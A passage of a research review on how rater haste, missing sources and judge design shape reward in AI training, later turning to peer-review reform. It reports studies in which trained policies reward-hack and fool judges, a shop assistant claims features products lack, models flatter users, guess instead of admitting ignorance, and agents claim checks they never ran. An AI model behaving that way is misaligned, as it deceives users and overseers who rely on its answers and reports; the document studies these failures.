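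The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess whether these openings contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training openings and 86.4% of the validation openings as insufficient.

A rerun of the original code with the general reward model produced a policy that gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time, so it's unsurprising that accuracy in the original experiment went from about 52% to about 50%.

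Chandna and colleagues then gave both the reward model and the policy the full story. To do this, they had to replace Llama 2, the small Meta model in the original experiment, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, or from 36% to 70% according to their appendix. The reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

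To find out which change was responsible, the researchers withheld the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the story was essential for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell, didn't come back. The new model or the new prompts had probably removed it, but the researchers didn't test which. The prompts are a plausible cause because they told the reward model to distrust any quotation that an automatic check couldn't find in the story.

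Defining reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy is also narrow, because it excludes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance. Such a policy has still learned to please the judge without getting better at the task.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their critique. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They also had no human raters, so it's unknown how convincing their improved model's remaining wrong answers were. If the false positive rate had still jumped from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, people would have been worse at spotting errors. But with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen slightly, from about 24% to 20%.

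Their objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Is having no source like having no time?

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the article from the reward model. In their view, this makes the experiment a fair simulation of hurried rating, because people with only a few minutes can't check every answer against a long article.

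In the worked model of a hurried rater, the weight on what the rater finds shrinks towards zero as checking time does, so a judge with no source is the extreme case. But at two minutes, the findings still got a weight of 0.09, so the policy could earn some reward by improving its substance. With no source, the weight is zero, and better substance earns more reward only if it also happens to look better.

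Before training, raters with three minutes and the full passage gave the right verdict in 57% to 59% of cases. That accuracy is poor, but a reward model can still learn something from thousands of slightly informative ratings.

A reward model can learn to check an argument against its source only if it has the source. Even if a person skims a story for three minutes before voting, a developer could train the reward model on that vote with the whole story attached. The reward model could then learn from the cases where a rater did find the decisive passage. Without the story, even careful ratings would teach it mainly what a good argument sounds like. The raters behind the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so haste can't explain why it was easy to fool.

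The reply is least convincing about the policy's own input, because rushing a rater doesn't stop the model from reading the story. The researchers also said that common training software cuts off long texts and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. This may be true, but it is a separate problem from hurried rating. The run that rewarded correctness slightly supports their reply, because accuracy on the reading task improved. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something from them.

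The reading experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether short checking time is a cause, but it shows that arguments optimised against a judge without the source can also mislead people who have the source and three minutes to use it. Tricks that work on a reward model often look silly to a person, so this result wasn't obvious in advance. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human test, so they haven't contradicted it.

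The programming experiment is closer to hurried rating. Its reward came from a partial check based on what people actually did, and programs that failed the easy tests received no reward. Correctness still barely improved, but the false positive rate rose by 18 percentage points.

In a direct test, people would rate the same answers twice, once in three minutes and once in thirty. Researchers would fit a reward model to each set of ratings, give both reward models the full source, train a policy with each model and have experts check the results. Existing data can't easily replace this test because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets developers use for RLHF usually don't record how long raters spent on a task, their breaks or their workload.

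### Judges that think for longer or run code

The closest recent experiments use AI judges, whose effort is easy to vary. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller models as judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies with the judges' scores as the reward.

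On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge differed only modestly in how well they matched the gold standard, but they had very different effects in training. Policies trained with the instant judges earned steadily higher rewards, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges reached very high gold-standard scores, which were higher when the judges reasoned for longer.

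The outputs that earned these scores were bad, so the scores are weaker support for giving judges more time than they appear. The high-scoring policies had found a way to avoid the user's request while persuading the judge to score the response highly. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. A small Llama model that used it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

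The reasoning judges learned from the gold standard's written reasoning, so they may have learned to miss the same errors, which longer reasoning wouldn't reveal. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model to discourage the policy from exploiting such errors, although Liu and colleagues report that adding one didn't improve performance. Since the gold standard was itself an AI model that the policies could fool, the experiment can't establish whether longer reasoning improved the policies' outputs.

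The judges put their extra effort into thinking more about the same text, much as the rater with the contract might reread the two answers without opening the contract. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, instead let their judge run short programs to check requirements such as a word limit. The rubric-based judges they compared it with mostly only read the response.

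The policy trained with the most accurate side-by-side comparison judge stated that it had followed the instructions, but it did worse than the untrained policy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check. Policies trained with the code-running judge did better overall, most clearly at following instructions. A judge that counts the words in an answer doesn't need the answer's claim to have fewer than 200, which a judge that only reads can mistake for evidence.

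The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the judges differed in other ways. The code-running judge scored each response separately, used rubrics written without reference to any response, and was a smaller model with different training. Still, in both experiments, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to the policy that training with it would produce. Once training starts, the policy can move towards the kinds of answers the judge misjudges.

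### A shop assistant the customer can't check

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had information the user lacked. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for truth. In a simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. An AI assistant can see the product's specifications, though they sometimes don't list the feature.

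The researchers compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives one model's results for the cheapest product in each scenario.

| What the specifications said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

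If the three situations were equally common, the specifications would have supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% after. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave each option as a measure of its beliefs. After training, its claims to customers depended much less on those beliefs, although its beliefs about which products had the feature were not much less accurate. This avoids the main problem with the reading experiment, where the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly. Here, when a product lacked the feature, the model had that information and often claimed the opposite.

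However, more time wouldn't have helped the customer, who had no specifications to read. The experiment limited the information available to the rater, like the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, and didn't vary rating time. Its results apply to hurried raters only to the extent that leaving information unread has the same effect as not having it.

Training also increased paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An assistant might describe a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. The loss to the buyer associated with paltering nearly doubled. A rater who checks each sentence separately could approve them all and still be misled.

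These findings depend on another AI model's labels. When people labelled paltering and empty rhetoric, they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched them perfectly where at least 80% of them agreed. The trained behaviour carried over only weakly outside the shop. On two other sets of questions, the increases were much smaller, at no more than about 10% for any kind of misleading language.

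### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiment on optimising for persuasion measured changes of opinion instead of ratings. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. They measured how far participants' opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. An AI model with web search then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

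In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The loss of accuracy is small, but picking the best of a dozen replies is much milder optimisation than a long run of reinforcement learning.

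Learning from what persuaded people doesn't always make a model less truthful. A different use of the same kind of data, training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

Instructions mattered more. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Across the study, conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional claim. The number of claims may be a surface cue, like the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiment.

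The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If false claims are a by-product, a reward for persuasion produces them because it encourages the model to make many claims and doesn't penalise mistakes. Checking some claims and penalising false ones might then improve accuracy without making the model much less persuasive.

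In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, which would leave about 25 seconds to read and check each of the 22 claims.

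However, participants weren't trying to check anything, and the researchers didn't vary how much time participants had. They also measured changes in political opinion rather than ratings of answer quality. The study is good evidence that optimising for persuasion can reduce accuracy, but applying it to RLHF requires assuming that raters reward what persuades them.

In a comparison of two released versions of GPT-4o, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were thought to be about the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later training. The details of that training aren't public, so it's unclear whether human ratings were the cause.

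## What preference data and released chatbots show

Developers train released chatbots on large collections of ratings and votes. This data is closer to real training than the small experiments were, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers who studied it didn't vary how much time raters had. Haste could have caused many of the biases they found, but so could the raters' tastes, instructions, pay or lack of expertise.

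### Confident answers hide their mistakes

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They told several language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Online workers, who couldn't see those instructions, then marked each answer for factual errors and other faults. The researchers checked a sample themselves.

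| Instruction to the model | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but workers marked errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked at most about 60 answers of each kind. The cautious answers had fewer real errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

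The workers may have missed errors because they hurried. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer and were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But looking up a fact lowered a worker's hourly pay, so pay explains the missed errors just as well. The researchers also knew the task better than the workers did.

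In a separate test, other workers gave 900 answers an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This could mean people don't care much about accuracy, but workers also marked the errors used in the analysis. If workers missed most of the factual errors, the analysis would underestimate how much a known error matters to people.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for a separate score on each quality improved the judgements of AI raters, especially on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers. Clearer instructions may therefore do little for people who can't or don't check the answers. This fits the trial in which padding a peer review raised every score that evaluators gave it.

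Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, timed raters with a relevant education as they assessed answers about climate change. The raters generally spent less time on an answer's presentation, such as its style and grammar, than on its scientific content. This supports the idea that presentation takes less time to judge than content.

Accuracy is an exception, because raters judged it faster than the other three aspects of content (specificity, completeness and uncertainty). They may have judged whether an answer sounded right, since their instructions allowed brief look-ups but advised against extensive research. If so, the instructions restricted their checking more than any time limit did.

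Raters also took longer to give low scores than high ones. Those who gave 1 or 2 out of 5 had to say what was wrong, which explains some of the delay. But raters also gave a 5 faster than a 3, though neither score required an explanation, so a rater in a hurry would save time by giving a high score.

Even so, these raters didn't give answers high marks for content just because they were well presented. In one round, GPT-4's answers averaged more than 4.3 for style, clarity and grammar, but 3.77 for accuracy and 2.72 for completeness. The completeness score was probably low partly because answers were limited to three or four sentences.

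### Raters who contradict themselves

Hurried raters might also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked how often the same person scored very similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in two public collections of ratings. This happened in 20% of the comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

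In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

These errors didn't cancel out. On average, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

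The new verdicts were not necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent, so strictness may produce consistency rather than consistency producing strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters improves a reward model.

They also considered whether the raters were not paying attention. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted it well. They think people often have no settled opinion to report. More time is unlikely to help with that, since a rater who thinks for ten minutes still won't know how many points "Hi there!" deserves. It might have helped with the two reactor requests, although a rater would also need enough technical knowledge to see that both were for the same thing.

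### A length-matched comparison

Reward models do not score answers under time pressure, so if one favours long answers, the cause must lie in its training data, the language model it is built on or the developer's attempts to correct it. Researchers measure this bias by changing an answer's length while keeping its correctness the same.

In an invented example, a reward model scores two short answers to the question of how much 20 pens cost if four cost £3. One reaches the correct total of £15 and scores 2.1. The other, about the same length, reaches a wrong total of £12 and scores 2.4. A researcher then pads the correct answer to more than twice its length without changing the reasoning, and its score rises to 2.9, higher than the wrong answer's.

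One question is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the test with many. If the correct answer wins 60% of the time at matched length and 80% when padded, padding raises its win rate by 20 percentage points. If it wins only 45% of the time when padded, the reward model penalises length.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five reward models, using school maths problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184, and the padded correct ones 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it often picked the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

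This matters for the third link in the argument, in which the reward model learns the raters' weighting. A developer who knows about a bias can remove or even reverse it, however rushed the raters were.

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an AI judge to compare chatbot answers, and it favoured long ones, so a preference for length doesn't require a hurried person either. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates statistically what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those from public votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so the AI judge had probably overvalued length even more than the public did.

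Removing every effect of length would also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the link between length and reward to useful content, and a finding that reward levels off after about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). This would make sense if the first few sentences usually add information and later ones often don't.

### Reward models that dislike doubt and correction

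Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that expressed no doubt. A policy trained with such a reward would earn more by guessing confidently than by admitting that it might be wrong.

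A rater with no time to check two answers might well choose the more confident one, and a reward model could learn that preference from the rater's choices. But many people simply like direct answers, and rating guidelines may tell raters to prefer them.

Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Three of them came from the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates ranged from 24% to 43%. Hurried raters can't easily explain that gap if all three models learned from the same ratings.

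Agreement was also harder to correct than length. The researchers found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length. Removing it greatly reduced the length bias and lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so removing its effect on a reward model's scores isn't safe.

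*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on most prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models scored answers that corrected the user higher on average than answers that agreed. The researchers generated 64 answers of each kind for each of many prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and on those, training would still push a policy towards agreement.

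The biases may be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which a policy trained to exploit a preference for length also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit a preference for sycophancy also gave longer answers. A developer who corrects only one bias could therefore leave the policy another way to earn the same reward.

*From Lists to Emojis*, a study of how formatting affects preference models, found that less than 1% of biased data was enough to add a significant bias. A small batch of hurried ratings may therefore bias a model even when the other ratings are careful. But the researchers added the biased data on purpose, and ordinary haste probably produces a weaker pattern.

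### Correcting the votes on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors write their own questions and vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. According to Arena, people had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group behind the site separated style from the rest of a model's appeal. It added style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

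$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here *r* is the strength of each model, each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so 600 tokens against 400 gives (600 − 400)/(600 + 400), or 0.2, and so does 60 against 40. It then put all the features on a common scale.

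Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249. The effects of lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage in a single vote, but it was enough to change the order of the leaderboard.

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
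|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place moved to 4th, 11th and 18th. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, even though length had the larger effect overall. Long answers often have more formatting, so correcting for one partly corrects for the other.

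The corrected ranking isn't necessarily accurate. LMSYS points out that a chatbot that explains its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and better, and the correction would then penalise useful work. The group planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

It's also impossible to tell from the votes whether haste was responsible. Visitors are unpaid, have no deadline, and can vote without checking anything. They may also genuinely want a longer answer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* estimated the effect of length at 0.238 in April 2025, close to the earlier figure. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style had different effects for answers that used web search, so the site left that ranking uncorrected for style by default. People's preferences seem to depend on the task.

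The effect of tone is a clearer example of taste. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the negative answers won because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Those voters got what they wanted, so more time to judge the answers wouldn't have changed their minds.

In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left, a bias that quality and taste can't easily explain. Arena doesn't give a reason, but perhaps people who had come to get something done clicked the first answer to move on. This kind of carelessness wouldn't push models towards polish, because how an answer is written doesn't affect which side of the screen it appears on.

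Developers have also tuned models to win such votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the version of Meta's Llama 4 on its leaderboard as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That version fell in the rankings when LMArena corrected for length, formatting, tone and emojis, while Claude 3.7 rose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying on one leaderboard may lead developers to improve their scores without making real progress.

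### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that the new reward had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only that reward.

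OpenAI released the update after the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the measurements over their impressions, even though none of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.

Unlike paid raters, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no time limit or guidelines. They choose when to rate, usually rate answers to their own questions, and may know the subject better than a contractor would. But they like being told that they're right, much as authors in the peer-review study gave higher marks to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Contractors have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else.

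More time to check answers would therefore have been a poor remedy. In its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, meaning people's immediate reactions to an answer rather than how their use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone could study a flattering answer for an hour, like it, and still be worse off after a month of such answers. OpenAI didn't specify whether the main reward signal relied partly on paid ratings, but if it did, those raters may have helped to restrain the sycophancy.

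### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model trained to look good should tend to avoid answering "I don't know." The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that leading models from different developers gave wrong answers, rather than declining to answer, on 4% to 59% of the questions they didn't get right. These percentages don't show how many wrong answers each model gives overall. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the rest gives 6, but it leaves 54 questions unanswered, so some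 users would prefer the first model.

Still, such a large difference between leading models suggests that human raters' dislike of doubt doesn't make guessing unavoidable. For questions with known answers, developers can also discourage guessing without asking raters to check anything, by using software that penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The rates alone can't show whether this explains the difference, or whether some developers' raters had more time, more expertise or different instructions.

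Besides guessing, models can make their work look better than it is by misreporting what they did. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index based on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models worked as agents, carrying out tasks for users. Newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes claimed checks they hadn't performed. A user who sees only the final report can't easily catch this, even with unlimited time, but a log of the agent's actions might let them catch it in seconds.

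## Review designs meant to withstand overload, and how they performed

Journals, conferences and research funders often can't get enough reviewing time, so many have changed how they review. Some try to attract fewer submissions or find more reviewers, while others ask for less precise verdicts, reward careful work or use AI. Most trials of these designs measured time saved, how much people liked them, or whether decisions matched those of the old system. A design could do well on all of these measures and still favour polished work, because reviewers swayed by polish can still work quickly, like the process and agree with each other.

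### Caps, fees and shorter applications

The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to cap how many applications each researcher can submit. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited each lead researcher to six a year, after finding one who had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit stops people from using AI to submit large numbers of applications, and it makes them choose their best ideas. But according to NIH, few applications come from people who exceed it. If a cap removed 2% of applications, a reviewer who spends five hours on each would gain about six minutes per application.

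Fees discourage every author a little rather than stopping a few. In Bergstrom and Gross's example, where acceptance is worth ten times the cost of submitting, doubling that cost would cut the share of authors who submit from about 77% to about 55%. But a fee may deter authors with little funding rather than those with weak papers. If only one journal raised its submission cost, Bergstrom and Gross also expect that it would lose strong authors to its rivals and attract weaker ones hoping for less competition.

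Editors can also desk-reject papers, which means rejecting them without sending them to reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's simulations of a single journal, desk rejection meant reviewers had fewer papers to read, authors had fewer papers rejected, and the published papers were better. If several journals share the same reviewers, though, each has too little reason to be strict, because every review it requests also takes up time that reviewers could give to the others. Bergstrom and Gross also assume that an editor's quick look is noisy but doesn't favour polish. In the worked model of a hurried rater, surface cues matter most when the look is quick, so a sound paper that looks weak might never reach a reviewer who would recognise its quality.

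Bergstrom and Gross suggest two ways to save reviewing time without asking anyone to judge faster. Editors could assess revised papers themselves, and journals that reject a paper could send their reviews to the next journal. The next journal would then not have to start again, but it would also receive any mistakes in those reviews.

In a two-stage call, applicants submit a short outline, and the funder invites only the strongest to write a full proposal. Suppose a full proposal takes 25 days, as it typically did in the UK survey. If 100 people each spent three days on an outline and the funder invited 30 of them to continue, they would spend 1,050 days in total instead of 2,500. Most of that saving goes to applicants. Reviewers could have more to read, because outlines take little time to write and may attract more applicants.

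The Canadian competition in which busier reviewers gave lower marks had two stages. In the first stage, which used short documents, busier reviewers disagreed more. The Dutch experiment without full proposals is only weak evidence that short documents are enough, because panels that judged mostly by CV would have passed its test.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes a similar split for scientific papers. People would read a short brief and decide whether the research is worthwhile, while machines would check the experimental record behind it. The brief could become a sales pitch, but Kostakos argues that a seductive brief would fail the machine check if its claims didn't trace back to sound results, and that rerunning an analysis is a much stronger test than having a tired reviewer skim the methods. That seems right for claims a machine can check, but reviewers would still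 be judging importance from a text that is short and therefore easy to polish.

### Applicants who review each other

Distributed review requires every applicant to review other applicants' proposals. If each applicant reviews eight, each proposal gets eight reviews, however many people apply. The number of reviewers therefore grows with the number of applications, which should weaken the loop in which more submissions lead to poorer reviewing and poorer reviewing leads to more submissions.

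The European Southern Observatory tested distributed review, in which applicants judge each other's proposals, with about 170 astronomers who had applied for telescope time. Each reviewed eight proposals, and their verdicts agreed with those of the regular panels about as well as panel members agreed with each other before meeting. The Volkswagen Foundation has also run distributed review alongside an ordinary panel. Agreement with a panel suggests that applicants can do its job, but it doesn't show that either group is right, since both might prefer the same fluent proposals.

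Applicants can also improve their own chances by marking down their rivals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, used distributed review for a fellowship programme on AI, a field that changes so fast that reviewers are hard to find. Van den Besselaar and Mom (2026) report in *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review* that UKRI discouraged unfair marking by giving applicants extra credit if their reviews resembled those of other reviewers, but warn that this encourages conservative reviewing.

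Rewarding agreement could also encourage reviewers to rely on surface cues. A reviewer who finds an obscure error can't be sure that others have found it, and so risks losing the credit for agreement by marking the proposal down. But everyone can see whether a proposal is well written. The reward is safe only if reviewers are more likely to agree about substance than about style.

### Seven people and a shared website

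Van den Besselaar and Mom studied the Peer Circle, a review design that the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation tried in 2022. The foundation, which pays for foreign researchers to work in Germany, was short of reviewers. About 60% of the people it invited to review declined, and 100 of the 235 applications in its usual process got only one review instead of two.

In a Peer Circle, about seven people share about eleven applications per round and discuss them anonymously online. One or two of them write a full review of each application, and the others comment on the parts they understand, such as the statistics. Because nobody needs to master every part of every application, the foundation could recruit younger researchers as well as the senior professors it usually asks.

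Over two rounds in four fields, 29 people reviewed 89 applications, which would normally have needed 178 reviewers. But the design may not have saved time. Circle members were logged in for an average of 32 hours in the first round, and the eight who estimated their own time gave a similar average of four working days. At that rate, the circles spent about 21 hours on each application. Two conventional reviewers would spend ten hours in total if each took five, the median in the UK survey.

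Logged-in time is a rough measure, because people can leave a page open or work offline. Members' active time online also halved in the second round, perhaps because they had learned the system. But if their total time halved too, it would still roughly equal that of two UK reviewers. Van den Besselaar and Mom conclude that Peer Circles take considerably less time overall, but their figures are better evidence for fewer reviewers than for fewer hours.

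Peer Circle members can share what they have found before anyone reaches a verdict, so one person's discovery of a statistical error can change everyone's assessment. This is an advantage over averaging more independent verdicts.

Circle members can also share mistakes. About half of those interviewed said they tended to follow other people's comments, especially the first reviewer's. Almost all denied that this had caused groupthink, but groupthink is hard for members to notice. The foundation's committee later spent less time discussing applications from the circles, either because the circles had resolved more of the uncertainty or because they had agreed too early.

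The evidence on quality is weaker still. About 90% of members thought the circles' reviews were high quality, and 80% thought they were at least as good as conventional ones, but members were assessing their own work. Van den Besselaar and Mom also used software that counts different kinds of words, which scored the circles' reviews at 48 out of 100 for "authenticity", compared with 32 for conventional reviews. This score measures style, so a review that only sounds honest could score as well as an honest one.

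For two groups of chemists, they also counted how many of each applicant's papers were among the most cited. A committee that chose applicants by citation counts alone would do very well on this measure. Reviewers in both systems mostly discussed how many publications applicants had, how often these were cited and the standing of the journals, and several members admitted that people scanned applicants' papers without studying them.

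### Drawing lots among the middle

A partial lottery is based on the view that reviewers can't reliably separate applications of similar quality. The funder accepts the clearly strong applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. The Dutch experiment gives some support for this view, since panellists who had the full proposals agreed barely more often than chance.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses statistics to decide which applications can enter the draw for funding. It estimates each application's rank, with a range of uncertainty based on the variation in reviewers' scores. An application can enter the draw if its range includes the funding cut-off. This method accounts for noise in the scores but doesn't correct a bias that pushes them all in the same direction. If every reviewer gives an application a high score because it is elegantly written,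 the method will place it clearly above the cut-off.

Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among the applications that reviewers consider good enough. The Academy reported that awards went to a more diverse group of researchers and institutions. That is a benefit if the old process was unfair to some groups, but it doesn't show whether the funded research was better. Van den Besselaar and Mom report that researchers, especially those early in their careers, have become more willing to accept lotteries.

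Using a lottery to decide close cases splits the incentive to polish an application between two places in the ranking, but doesn't reduce it overall. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants. Under an ordinary ranking, moving from 21st place to 20th raises an applicant's chance of a grant from zero to 100%. If the funder instead supports the top 10 and draws 10 winners from the next 20, that move makes no difference. But moving from 31st to 30th raises the chance from zero to 50%, and moving from 11th to 10th raises it from 50% to 100%.

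The lottery also gives applicants ranked between 21st and 30th a 50% chance of funding instead of none. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, better odds for weaker authors lead more of them to submit. A funder could therefore save time on close decisions but spend some of it reviewing additional applications.

### Rating reviewers and asking authors

A careless reviewer can get a good paper rejected and usually suffers no penalty. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes that authors rate their reviewers, who could earn public badges for good work. To stop authors from punishing harsh reviewers, a conference would release each review in two stages. Authors would first see the summary, strengths and questions, and rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and overall score only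 after submitting that rating.

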